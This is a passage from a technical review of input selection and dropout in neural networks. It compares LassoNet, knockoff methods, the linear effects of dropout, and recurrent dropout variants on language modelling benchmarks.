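A network can find the right inputs without learning the function. In another test, the target was 10 · ||x₂ − x₁| − |x₄ − x₃||. A network with one hidden layer soon found the four inputs as n grew, but its prediction error stopped improving because it could not represent the nested absolute values. A network with two hidden layers found the inputs and learned the function, while one with three needed more data.

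On 14 real classification datasets, the strict λ removed far more inputs than LassoNet with cross-validation, usually with lower accuracy. The table gives the average number of inputs kept for five of these datasets, with accuracy in brackets. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, used here with a separate procedure for selecting inputs.

| Dataset | Inputs | LassoNet | Concave penalty, λ from noise | XGBoost |
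|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS patients | 23 | 22.1 (87.7%) | 3.2 (88.1%) | 6.6 (88.8%) |
| Company bankruptcy | 95 | 50.3 (96.8%) | 2.7 (96.8%) | 10.1 (96.7%) |
| Phone motion sensors | 561 | 560.6 (97.7%) | 8.6 (93.0%) | 61.9 (98.4%) |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 617.0 (94.4%) | 15.2 (81.3%) | 98.1 (92.7%) |
| Newsgroup posts | 4,862 | 4,247.6 (95.9%) | 13.7 (84.7%) | 54.4 (94.8%) |

The concave penalty was less accurate than LassoNet on 11 of the 14 datasets, equal on two and better on one. On the newsgroup posts, XGBoost came within about one point of LassoNet with 54 inputs, so the strict λ must have discarded useful words along with the noise. LassoNet often removed almost no inputs.

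### LassoNet with more inputs than examples

Du, Li and colleagues (December 2025) tested LassoNet on harder problems in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*. The inputs were Gaussian, and five of them were informative. The five targets were nonlinear, ranging from a weighted sum of squares to a function with products of several inputs. LassoNet had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, with all other settings left at their defaults.

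With 2,000 examples, LassoNet was almost perfect on the sum of squares as the number of inputs rose from 200 to 1,000, although no input has a linear effect on that target. On the other four targets, it got clearly worse as inputs were added. Between 1,000 and 5,000 inputs, its selection deteriorated quickly once inputs outnumbered examples. Linear LASSO was the worst method throughout, as expected for targets with so little linear trend. Du and colleagues acknowledge that LassoNet might have done better with a tuned architecture.

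Du and colleagues' method does not use gradient descent. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the average of y(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, equals the average matrix of second derivatives of the target function. An irrelevant input has a row of zeros in this matrix, so the method estimates the matrix from the data and keeps the inputs that contribute to the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Du and colleagues proved that this finds the exact set of inputs with a sample of order d², or of order s log d if a screening step first discards most of the columns. The guarantee applies to what the algorithm actually computes because the calculation has no local minima. But the method requires the distribution of the inputs to be known or estimated, and it cannot detect a purely linear effect, whose second derivative is zero.

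### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A scientist selecting genes for further study may care less about exact recovery than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The knockoff method controls this rate for any model, including a network. The modeller creates an artificial copy of each input that has the same correlations with the other inputs but is independent of the target given the real inputs. Swapping an input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of the inputs and copies unchanged.

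The modeller then trains one model on all 2d columns and subtracts the importance of each copy from that of its original. For an irrelevant input, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones come from irrelevant inputs. If 40 inputs have differences above a threshold t and one has a difference below −t, the estimated false discovery rate at t is (1 + 1)/40, or 5 per cent. The modeller selects the inputs whose differences are above the lowest threshold that meets the target rate.

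This guarantee only requires training to treat each input and its copy alike, as it does when the network starts from symmetric random weights. Training doesn't have to reach a global optimum. A badly trained network finds fewer informative inputs, but the false discovery rate stays under control as long as the copies are accurate.

*GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) measured each input's importance by the length of its first-layer weight vector, wⱼ, under the penalty λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖^a. When inputs are strongly correlated, the choice of λ and a can determine which of several similar inputs survives. GRIP2 therefore drew new values of both every 25 to 50 training steps and averaged the lengths over the whole run. The simulation had 20,000 examples and 500 inputs with weak signals, and each of the 100 informative inputs sat between irrelevant neighbours. When the correlation between neighbours was 0.8,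 GRIP2 found more of the informative inputs than any other knockoff method tested, including one based on linear LASSO.

The advantage is less clear on real data. Zou and Tian looked for HIV mutations that cause resistance to seven drugs. They set a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent and checked the results against a published list of mutations. GRIP2 found 22.2 per cent of the listed mutations and the linear LASSO method found 19.1 per cent, a gap of about one standard error. An older network method, DeepPINK, selected nothing. For lopinavir, the linear method found more than twice as many mutations as GRIP2. For indinavir, GRIP2's share of false discoveries was 7.9 per cent, above the target. The copies in this test matched only the correlations in the sample, and the exact guarantee for copies made this way covers linear models but not networks.

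## Does ordinary dropout suppress uninformative inputs?

Unlike LASSO, dropout removes nothing permanently. It drops a new random selection of units at each training step, and the trained network uses every unit and input. Input dropout drops input variables, and hidden dropout drops units inside the network. Both often reduce overfitting, but not necessarily by suppressing uninformative inputs.

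### The algorithm and its rationale

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) introduced dropout for feedforward networks. For each training example, each unit stays in the network with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise outputs zero. Backpropagation then updates the weights of the remaining network. After training, the modeller switches dropout off and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by q, so that the next layer receives the same average input as during training. Modern software usually divides the remaining units' outputs by q during training instead, which has the same effect.

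Hinton and colleagues had two reasons for using dropout, neither of which concerns irrelevant inputs. The first was to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only because certain other units correct its mistakes. Such combinations often fit chance patterns in the training data, and dropout makes them harder to form because any of the units may be missing. The second was to average many models with little computation. A network with N units that can be dropped has 2ᴺ thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the full network with scaled weights approximates their average prediction. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) tested this approximation on the MNIST handwritten digits and had to average about 50 random thinned networks to match the single scaled one.

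The usual keep probabilities are 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. In the 2012 experiments on MNIST, the best comparable network without dropout made 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hidden dropout reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20 per cent of the pixels reduced it to about 110. Srivastava and colleagues later measured an error rate of 1.62 per cent for a network with an L2 penalty, 1.60 per cent when they added an L1 penalty late in training, and 1.25 per cent when they combined dropout with L2. With only 100 or 500 training images, however, dropout did not help.

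MNIST is a poor guide to tables with many irrelevant columns, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the network can often do without one of them. An early test on genetic data is closer to that case. Srivastava and colleagues used 1,014 inputs and 2,932 training examples to predict how cells splice RNA. Dropout scored 567 bits (higher is better), compared with 440 for a network that relied on early stopping, 487 for a support vector machine on a reduced set of inputs, and 623 for Bayesian neural networks. Dropout controlled overfitting here, but the experiment does not show what happened to the weights on irrelevant inputs.

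### The claim that dropout selects variables

Dixon (2017), in *Sequence Classification of the Limit Order Book using Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls dropout "a model or variable selection technique". The paper predicts the next price movement in S&P 500 futures from the buy and sell orders waiting in the market. It gives a rule of thumb: with 100 variables and a dropout parameter of 0.1, training searches for models with 10 variables. (The text describes the parameter as the probability of removing a variable, but the formulas use it as the keep probability q, which is the reading that gives 10.)

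Each training step in this case uses about 10 of the 100 variables. The next step uses a different 10, and the algorithm doesn't compare these subsets or keep the best one. Each variable takes part in about a tenth of the steps whether it is useful or not, and the finished network uses all of them.

Dixon cites Srivastava and colleagues in support, but their paper presents dropout as model averaging. Dixon also notes that the training objective is closely related to ridge regression with a g-prior, a Bayesian method that shrinks all the least-squares weights by the same factor. Input dropout does exactly this in the simplest linear model, and shrinking every weight equally does not select among the inputs.

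### Dropout in linear regression

Suppose a linear model has weights wⱼ, and dropout multiplies each entry xᵢⱼ of the training table by a random rᵢⱼ, which is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The prediction for example i is then Σⱼ rᵢⱼxᵢⱼwⱼ. Its mean over the random masks is q times the ordinary prediction, and its variance is q(1 − q) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ². The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Adding this up over the training examples gives

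‖y − qXw‖² + q(1 − q) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² wⱼ²,

where y is the list of targets, X is the training table and ‖xⱼ‖² is the sum of squares of its j-th column. After training, the model uses the weights vⱼ = qwⱼ. In terms of these, the objective is

‖y − Xv‖² + ((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² vⱼ².

Srivastava and colleagues derived both forms. The second is ridge regression in which each column has a penalty strength proportional to its sum of squares. The factor (1 − q)/q is 0.25 when q is 0.8 and 1 when q is 0.5.

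If the columns are at right angles to one another and have a mean square of 1, the solution is

vⱼ = q · zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the least-squares weight. Where LASSO's soft thresholding would set small weights to zero, input dropout multiplies every weight by the same number. With q = 0.8, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a noise weight of 0.03 becomes 0.024, so the informative input is no further ahead of the noise than before. If the model is a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction, dropout changes none of its decisions.

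### Dropout and LASSO on the same problem

As a worked example, take 1,000 training examples and 500 such columns, five of which have a true weight of 0.5 while the rest have zero. The noise in the target has standard deviation σ = 1, and the inputs are also uncorrelated in new data. The excess risk of input dropout is then

q²σ²d/n + (1 − q)² · (sum of squared true weights).

The first term comes from noise in the estimated weights and the second from shrinking the true ones. Least squares (q = 1) has an excess risk of 0.50. The formula for random Gaussian inputs would give about 1.0, because such columns are never exactly orthogonal in a sample. With q = 0.8, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.05. The best q is 0.71, which a modeller would have to find by tuning.

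The table compares these results with LASSO at the threshold σ√(2 ln d / n), which is 0.11 here. In the last column, the same total squared signal is spread equally over all 500 inputs, so each true weight is 0.05.

| Method | Excess risk, 5 informative inputs | Excess risk, 500 weak inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Input dropout, q = 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Input dropout, best q | 0.36 | 0.36 |
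| LASSO at the threshold | 0.07 | 1.2 |

Input dropout gives the same result in both cases because its excess risk depends only on the total squared signal, not on how many inputs carry it. In the sparse case, about 0.32 of dropout's excess risk of 0.37 at q = 0.8 comes from the 495 irrelevant columns, and LASSO removes nearly all of that 0.32. When every input matters a little, LASSO at this threshold removes most of the signal and does barely better than always predicting the average, which has an excess risk of 1.25. Lowering the threshold to its best value for this case reduces LASSO's excess risk to about 0.47, which is still higher than dropout's.

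Adding irrelevant columns widens the gap between dropout and LASSO. When the number of columns increases from 500 to 1,000, with only five informative in both cases, dropout's excess risk at its best q rises from 0.36 to 0.56, while LASSO's rises only from 0.067 to 0.074.

More data does not remove all of the error that dropout adds either. If q stays at 0.8, the 0.05 from shrinking the true weights remains no matter how many examples there are. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues prove more generally in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) that, at a fixed dropout rate, the weights converge to a ridge solution, which usually differs from the best linear predictor. They recommend a dropout rate, 1 − q, that falls in proportion to 1/√n.

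The shrinkage is stronger for interactions between inputs. Suppose the target contains the product x₁x₂ of two independent inputs with mean zero. When dropout removes either input, the best guess for the product is zero. When both survive, software that divides by q passes on x₁/q and x₂/q, whose product is too large by a factor of 1/q². A flexible network trained on unlimited data therefore learns to multiply the product of the inputs it receives by q². With q = 0.8, it predicts only 64 per cent of a two-way interaction and 51 per cent of a three-way one on complete data.

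### The scale of the columns

Because the penalty on a column grows with its sum of squares, input dropout acts like an L2 penalty on standardised columns. This can help, but it can hurt when the low-variance columns are the noise, because an ordinary L2 penalty on the raw columns would shrink their weights most.

Suppose the 495 irrelevant columns in the sparse example have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. An L2 penalty that multiplies the informative weights by 0.91 then multiplies the irrelevant ones by 0.09, and the excess risk is about 0.02. Input dropout with q = 0.8 still multiplies every weight by 0.8, and its excess risk is still 0.37. If the irrelevant columns have the larger variance, the L2 penalty shrinks the informative weights more than the irrelevant ones, and dropout does better. Most modellers standardise their inputs, and the two penalties are then equivalent.

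### Beyond the averaged formula

The ridge formula averages over all possible masks, whereas training draws one mask at a time. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that theorists had hardly studied the weights this random process produces. In linear regression, the mean of these weights converges to the ridge solution. But with a constant step size, each new mask pushes the weights away from that solution, so they keep fluctuating however long training lasts. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber have argued that the relation between dropout and ridge is therefore subtler than the averaged formula suggests. Smaller steps towards the end of training reduce the fluctuation, but the weights then approach the ridge solution, which is not sparse.

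Changing how the model represents its weights does not make dropout produce sparse solutions either. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) studies linear models that write each weight as u² − v², which is closely related to the product form that helps gradient descent find sparse solutions. Dropout in such a model again adds an L2 penalty on the overall weight, scaled by the mean square of the column. *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017) reports that, in a small nonlinear network, dropout gave almost the same error as gradient descent with an L2 penalty. The simulation covers only one small problem, but its result is what the linear theory would predict.

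### Rare inputs in logistic regression

Dropout has a more distinctive effect in logistic regression. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that input dropout there adds approximately the penalty

½ · ((1 − q)/q) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model is completely unsure and about 0.02 when it is 98 per cent sure. A large weight therefore costs little if its column is zero on most examples and the model makes confident predictions on the rest.

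Suppose a word appears in 40 of 1,000 documents, and the modeller scales its column to have a value of 5 in those documents and zero elsewhere, which gives a mean square of 1. If the model is 98 per cent sure whenever the word appears, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ² is about 20. An irrelevant column with a value of 1 or −1 in every document has the same mean square. If the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of the other 960 documents, the sum for this column is about 241. For the same weight, the dropout penalty is therefore about 12 times as large on the irrelevant column, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would be the same on both.

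Wager and colleagues compared dropout with L2 regularisation in a simulation with 50 useful inputs, each active 4 per cent of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant inputs that were always active. They used 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, and repeated the simulation 100 times. On test cases with an active useful input, dropout was right 73 per cent of the time and L2 was right 66 per cent of the time. Over all test cases, most of which contained no signal, accuracy was 55 per cent for dropout and 53 per cent for L2.

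This protects against uninformative inputs, but only when the useful inputs are rare and the useless ones common. A rare word that appears in three training documents that happen to share a label also allows confident predictions, so dropout penalises it lightly too. According to the paper, dropout favours rare, useful inputs only if they work together with other inputs to make the predictions confident. The simulation did not include LASSO.

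The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as predictions become very confident. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) studied the exact penalty for linear classifiers. They found that, unlike an L1 or L2 penalty, it can rise and then fall as a weight grows from zero, and in some cases it stays below a fixed limit however large the weights become. They also constructed some data distributions on which dropout provably does better than L2 and others on which it does worse, so neither method is a safe default for a new dataset.

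### Rotational invariance

Hidden dropout preserves the network's rotational invariance because its random choice of units does not depend on the inputs. In the proof for gradient descent, the original and rotated networks can therefore use the same masks, so a dropped unit receives no update in either network. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Ng's lower bound therefore still applies to a network with hidden dropout at any rate, under the same conditions on the initial weights and the optimiser.

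Input dropout breaks rotational invariance. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the input (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Dropping the first column before the rotation leaves (0, 0), but dropping it afterwards leaves (0, 0.71). The effect of dropout therefore depends on which directions the columns represent, as does the effect of an L1 penalty.

But breaking the rotational symmetry isn't enough to find sparse signals. When the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the averaged penalty in linear regression is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which a rotation does not change. Gaussian inputs of equal variance come close to this. Input dropout should therefore do about as badly as rotation-invariant methods on the linear problem for which Warmuth and colleagues proved that those methods have an excess risk of about σ²d/n. It can benefit from treating columns separately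 only when they differ in some other way, for example when the useful ones are rarely nonzero.

### What hidden dropout does instead

If hidden dropout cannot pick out the informative columns, its success on noisy data needs another explanation. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, propose one using a model simple enough to solve. A network with two hidden units learns from noisy labels generated by a network with one hidden unit. Each learning unit's weight vector has one component along the generating unit's weight vector and an uninformative, perpendicular component that comes from noise.

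Without dropout, both units receive the same noise at every step, so their uninformative parts become similar and add up in the output. With dropout, each unit sometimes trains alone, so the uninformative parts differ more. If each part has length 1, their sum has a squared length of 4 when they point the same way but only 2 when they are at right angles. Dropout also slows learning of the true direction, because each unit gets fewer updates. With a label noise of 0.3 and a keep probability of 0.68, the reduction in the uninformative sum outweighed the slower learning, and the final error fell.

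So the noise in the first-layer weights partly cancels between units, but the uninformative weights remain. In a separate part of the paper, Mignacco and Mori analysed a network with irrelevant inputs and no dropout, and found that a strong enough L2 penalty kept the weights on those inputs small.

They also found that the best schedule begins without dropout, while the units are quickly learning the true direction, and then gradually lowers the keep probability. With noisier labels, dropout should start earlier and be stronger. When the labels have little noise, the best keep probability stays close to 1.

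Even the usual description of dropout as a penalty can fail in wide networks. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average over all hidden units. As the layer gets wider, each unit matters less, so randomly dropping half of them barely changes the output. The penalty comes from these random changes, so it fades too. The paper proves that the penalty remains in very wide networks only if the learning rate is of order one divided by the width, which is too small for practical training.

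At ordinary learning rates, dropout in this limit has the same effect as computing gradients for the full network and then updating only a random selection of units, with larger steps. Chizat and colleagues suggest that this may let some units take bigger steps than would otherwise be stable. Their theorem assumes squared error and bounded hidden units, and it does not directly cover input dropout. Still, the result makes it less likely that hidden dropout in a wide layer shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs through an implicit L2 penalty.

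### Training in a single pass

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once. A network that trains on each example only once has little chance to memorise it, so dropout has less overfitting to prevent. This reasoning fits a result from Srivastava and colleagues, who found that dropout reduced the error only from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent on about 200,000 news articles and suggested that the dataset's size was the reason.

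Dropout can still be useful in a single pass. The network that Mignacco and Mori analysed also sees every example once, and dropout lowered its error when the labels were noisy. Chizat and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2023 that found dropout effective in large language and vision models. Neither the theory nor these studies show that a model pretrained in one pass should use dropout by default. Language models are also a poor test of whether dropout suppresses irrelevant columns, because their inputs are sequences of words rather than tables in which certain columns are always useless.

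### Inputs that go missing after training

Input dropout is much better suited to handling inputs that disappear after training, because it simulates their loss during training. In the electricity example, suppose demand changes by one unit for each standard deviation of temperature, and two thermometers give identical readings when working. Each fails independently on one day in five, and the data feed then replaces its reading with zero, the average of the standardised readings.

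A model that uses only the first thermometer, with a weight of 1, has an expected squared error of 0.20 from these failures. A LASSO penalty does not discourage this model, because the sum of absolute weights is the same whether one thermometer carries the weight or both share it. Input dropout with q = 0.8 gives each thermometer a weight of 0.56 before the usual multiplication by q, and the expected error with these weights is 0.11. The modeller should skip that multiplication here because the new data have the same gaps as the training data. Including it raises the error to 0.15.

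This protection relies entirely on redundancy between columns. If the columns are orthogonal, the other columns contain no information about the missing one, and the dropout weights before scaling are the least-squares weights.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied missing inputs before dropout existed. They trained a linear classifier to minimise the loss under the worst possible deletion of up to K inputs, chosen separately for each training example, whereas dropout deletes inputs at random. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion removes the K inputs that contribute most to the correct answer. Training is then a convex problem that standard software can solve, though it has many more variables than an ordinary support vector machine.

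In one simulation, they set the most informative of 20 inputs to zero with increasing probability in the test data. The error of a support vector machine rose steadily, while that of the robust classifier stayed roughly constant. They also trained both methods on 50 images per digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The robust classifier again lost less accuracy. On a public set of spam emails, the robust classifier did better even with nothing deleted. On a second set, its advantage disappeared after about 20 of the 185 word counts were deleted, when both methods did no better than always choosing the more common class.

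Blanchet and colleagues connect this worst-case approach with dropout. They consider linear, logistic and related regressions in which each input is multiplied by an independent random factor that averages 1 and lies between 0 and 1/q. Because the loss is convex, the expected loss is greatest when the factor is always either 0 or 1/q, as it is in dropout. Training with input dropout therefore minimises the worst-case expected loss over all corruptions of this type.

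This guarantee also covers some measurement error. If q is 0.8, for example, it covers a meter that reads up to 25 per cent too high on some days and too low on others. It does not cover a sensor that fails permanently, because the sensor's factor would average 0 instead of 1. It also does not protect against the chance correlations that give irrelevant columns their weight, because it only compares the training data with corrupted versions of the same data.

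Filling in missing inputs sometimes works well without special training. Nakamura and Fukagata (2021), in *Robust training approach of neural networks for fluid flow state estimations*, trained a network on complete measurements from 32,768 grid points in the flow behind a square cylinder, then removed most of the points. Replacing the missing values with zeros caused much larger errors than interpolating from the remaining sensors. With cubic interpolation, the predicted flow still looked broadly right with 97 per cent of the points missing. Neighbouring points in a flow are strongly related, which is rarely true of neighbouring columns in a table.

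### Heavily corrupted inputs

The linear formula also covers extreme input dropout. As q approaches zero, the penalty dominates, and each column's weight approaches q times the weight it would have in a regression on that column alone. The model therefore stops adjusting for correlations between columns. Hinton and colleagues similarly compared extreme dropout to naive Bayes, a classifier that learns from each input separately and then combines the results.

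Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, found much the same in neural networks. They replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images of three datasets with noise, kept the labels correct and tested the networks on clean images. Even with 80 per cent of the pixels replaced, accuracy was at least about 70 per cent on all three datasets, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

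They then showed mathematically that a very wide network trained on almost pure noise assigns each image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. This simple rule holds for any number of layers and many types of unit. A pixel's weight is proportional to the difference between its class average and its overall average. For an uninformative pixel, the true difference is zero, but the difference in a finite sample almost never is, so heavy corruption leaves the pixel with a small weight instead of removing it. That weight shrinks as the number of examples grows.

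When Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted the test images as well, accuracy was highest when the training images were about as corrupted as the test images. Nearly clean training images were therefore best for clean test images. This seems to conflict with the 2012 result that dropping 20 per cent of the pixels improved accuracy on clean digits. The results probably differ because dropout draws new masks at every step, so the network eventually receives every pixel of every image, while corrupting a dataset once permanently removes information.

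For a modeller who expects missing inputs, this suggests setting the input dropout rate near the expected failure rate. The rate should not be based on the share of irrelevant columns. Even if 99 per cent of the columns are irrelevant, dropping 99 per cent of the inputs would remove the informative ones just as often as the rest.

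## What does recurrent dropout add for noisy sequences?

Many noisy inputs arrive as sequences. An hourly record from a power grid or a hospital bed may have hundreds of channels, some of them unrelated to the target. A recurrent network reads the record step by step and carries a memory forward, and recurrent dropout acts on that memory. Most of the evidence for recurrent dropout comes from text, where no input is pure noise.

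### The recurrent network and the LSTM

A simple recurrent network stores its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. At each step t it computes

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ contains the readings of the d channels, W the input weights, U the recurrent weights and b a constant for each unit. The weights are the same at every step, so their number does not grow with the length of the sequence. Dixon's order-book network, for example, has 32 channels, 20 hidden units and ten time steps, which takes 640 input weights and 400 recurrent ones. A feedforward network that Dixon trained for comparison treated the ten steps as 320 separate columns and needed 64,000 weights in its first layer alone.

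During training, the error signal travels back through all the steps and tends to shrink or explode on the way, so simple recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with a second memory called the cell state, c. Three gates with values between 0 and 1 control it: an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o. Each gate applies an S-shaped function to its own weighted sum of xₜ and hₜ₋₁. A fourth weighted sum, passed through tanh, gives a candidate update g. The network then computes

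cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ),

where ∘ multiplies the lists unit by unit. If a unit's forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely.

### Why a new mask at every step can erase memory

The obvious way to apply dropout to an LSTM's memory is to multiply the cell state by a new random mask mₜ of zeros and ones at every step. If each unit is kept with probability 0.9, its chance of never being zeroed in 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

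The usual multiplication by q after training causes a further problem because it happens at every step. With q = 0.9, a value stored 50 steps ago shrinks to 0.5 per cent of its size. Dividing by q during training instead makes a value that survives those 50 steps 194 times too large. Using the same mask for the whole sequence lets some units survive, but the scaling still shrinks their contents on new data.

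*Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth, 2016) derived this decay and tested it on sequences of 15 or 30 symbols. The network had to identify which of four ordered pairs of symbols a sequence contained, with one symbol in the first third and the other in the second third. The remaining symbols were irrelevant. With a keep probability of 0.5 and a new mask on the cell state at each step, the LSTM needed 10 to 20 times more training to solve the short task and never did better than chance (25 per cent) on the long one. With one mask per sequence, it was perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, because the scaling had erased the information it had learned to store.

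The decay occurs only when the mask is applied to the cell state. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) gives the usual, broader explanation that noise at each time step prevents a recurrent network from retaining long-term memory. But when Semeniuta and colleagues masked only the copy of hₜ₋₁ that enters the gates, the LSTM solved both tasks, even with new masks at every step. The cell state still passed between steps unmasked.

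### Five ways to protect the memory

*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) applies dropout between stacked LSTM layers but not to the recurrent connections. At time t, each layer receives the output of the layer below, multiplied elementwise by the dropout mask mₜ, and its own complete hidden state hₜ₋₁. In a network with L layers, information passes through dropout L + 1 times between input and prediction, regardless of how many time steps separate them.

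**One mask for the whole sequence.** Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced xₜ and hₜ₋₁ in all the gates with

mₓ ∘ xₜ and mₕ ∘ hₜ₋₁,

and kept both masks fixed from the first step to the last. They derived the fixed masks from a Bayesian argument. The cell state carries no mask, so it does not decay.

**Dropout on the candidate update.** Semeniuta and colleagues' own method is

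cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ (mₜ ∘ gₜ).

A dropped unit misses one update but keeps its earlier contents. After training, the scaling multiplies each update by q only once, instead of at every step.

**Zoneout.** Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues (2016), in *Zoneout*, made randomly chosen units repeat their previous value:

cₜ = zₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ∘ (fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ),

where zₜ is 1 for the units that stand still and 0 for the rest. The hidden state gets the same treatment with a separate mask. When dropout removes a candidate update, the forget gate can still shrink the old value, whereas zoneout preserves it exactly. Cells tolerate a lot of this. In a test on predicting characters, the best setting froze half the cells at each step but only 5 per cent of the hidden state.

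**Dropped recurrent weights.** Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, set random entries of the recurrent matrices to zero before each training pass:

U ← M ∘ U.

The same weights stay at zero for the whole pass, so the method requires no change to the LSTM's loop over time steps and works with fast standard software. Merity and colleagues dropped half of the recurrent weights.

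### Results on text

The standard test for these methods was the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with about 930,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. The network predicts each next word and is scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

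| Change | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout between layers (Zaremba and colleagues) | 114.5 | 78.4 | 1,500 units per layer instead of 200 |
| One mask per sequence (Gal and Ghahramani) | 78.4 | 73.4 | Masks on words, tuned L2 penalty, average of 1,000 random passes |
| Dropout on candidate updates (Semeniuta and colleagues) | 89.5 | 87.0 | Nothing |
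| Zoneout (Krueger and colleagues) | 78.4 | 77.4 | Nothing |

The largest improvement came from applying dropout only to the non-recurrent connections and using the larger network that this made possible. Zaremba and colleagues kept their network without dropout small because larger ones overfitted. Averaging ten networks without dropout gave a perplexity of 80.0, nearly as good as the single large network with dropout. For image captions, averaging networks without dropout removed dropout's advantage. Both results fit the idea that dropout works as a form of model averaging that takes little compute.

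Recurrent dropout improved perplexity by only 2.5 and 1.0 points in the last two rows of the table, where the networks already used dropout between layers. The effects of the two kinds of dropout overlap heavily. Semeniuta and colleagues' method cut perplexity from 125.2 to 96.8 when there was no dropout between layers. When it was combined with dropout between layers, dropping half of the candidate updates instead of a quarter worsened perplexity to 95.5.

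Recurrent dropout helped more when the network predicted single characters, which requires longer memory. In the same study, the score was 1.457 bits per character without dropout (lower is better), 1.326 with dropout between layers, 1.301 with dropout on candidate updates and 1.321 with both. Krueger and colleagues also trained LSTMs to recognise handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in scrambled order. The error rate was 10.2 per cent without regularisation, 7.5 per cent with dropout on candidate updates and 6.9 per cent with zoneout.

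Merity and colleagues dropped recurrent weights and reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. They also masked words and the connections between layers, varied the length of the training sequences, averaged the weights over the last part of training, penalised large activations and used the same word vectors for input and output. So these scores do not show how much dropping recurrent weights contributed.

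Tuning alone can make a large difference. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used a large automatic search to set the training options for several kinds of network, and found that standard LSTMs with proper regularisation beat newer designs that had appeared better. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) lists their scores as 58.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.9 on WikiText-2, almost the same as those of Merity and colleagues. Melis and colleagues regularised their networks too, so their result does not show that recurrent dropout is useless. But a gain of one or two points over someone else's published score is weak evidence for a new method.

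Language models are a poor test of how recurrent dropout handles noise columns, as they are for ordinary dropout. Only one of the 10,000 vocabulary columns is nonzero at each step, and it usually helps predict the next word, whereas an irrelevant sensor produces a reading at every step.

### What each mask does to an input channel

Recurrent dropout masks candidate updates, cells, hidden states or recurrent weights, but not the input variables. The affected units combine all the input channels, so masking them cannot drop a noise channel while keeping an informative one.

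The proof of rotational invariance for feedforward networks also holds for an LSTM with purely recurrent dropout, provided the same rotation applies at every step. The readings enter only through the sums Wxₜ, the random masks on the memory do not depend on the readings, and the gradient for the input weights is a combination of input vectors. With gradient descent and symmetric starting weights, the LSTM therefore treats the channels no differently from any rotated mixture of them. Ng's lower bound applies to it because a table is a set of one-step sequences.

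Input masks treat channels separately, and how often the network redraws them matters. With one mask per sequence, a dropped channel is missing for the whole sequence. For text, this means deleting every occurrence of a word. Gal and Ghahramani's example is "the dog and the cat", which can lose both copies of "the" but never just one. With a new mask at every step, the channel only has gaps, which the network can often fill from neighbouring readings. Using one mask per sequence therefore prepares the network better for a sensor that fails for a whole day, while redrawing the mask at every step suits a sensor that occasionally skips an hour.

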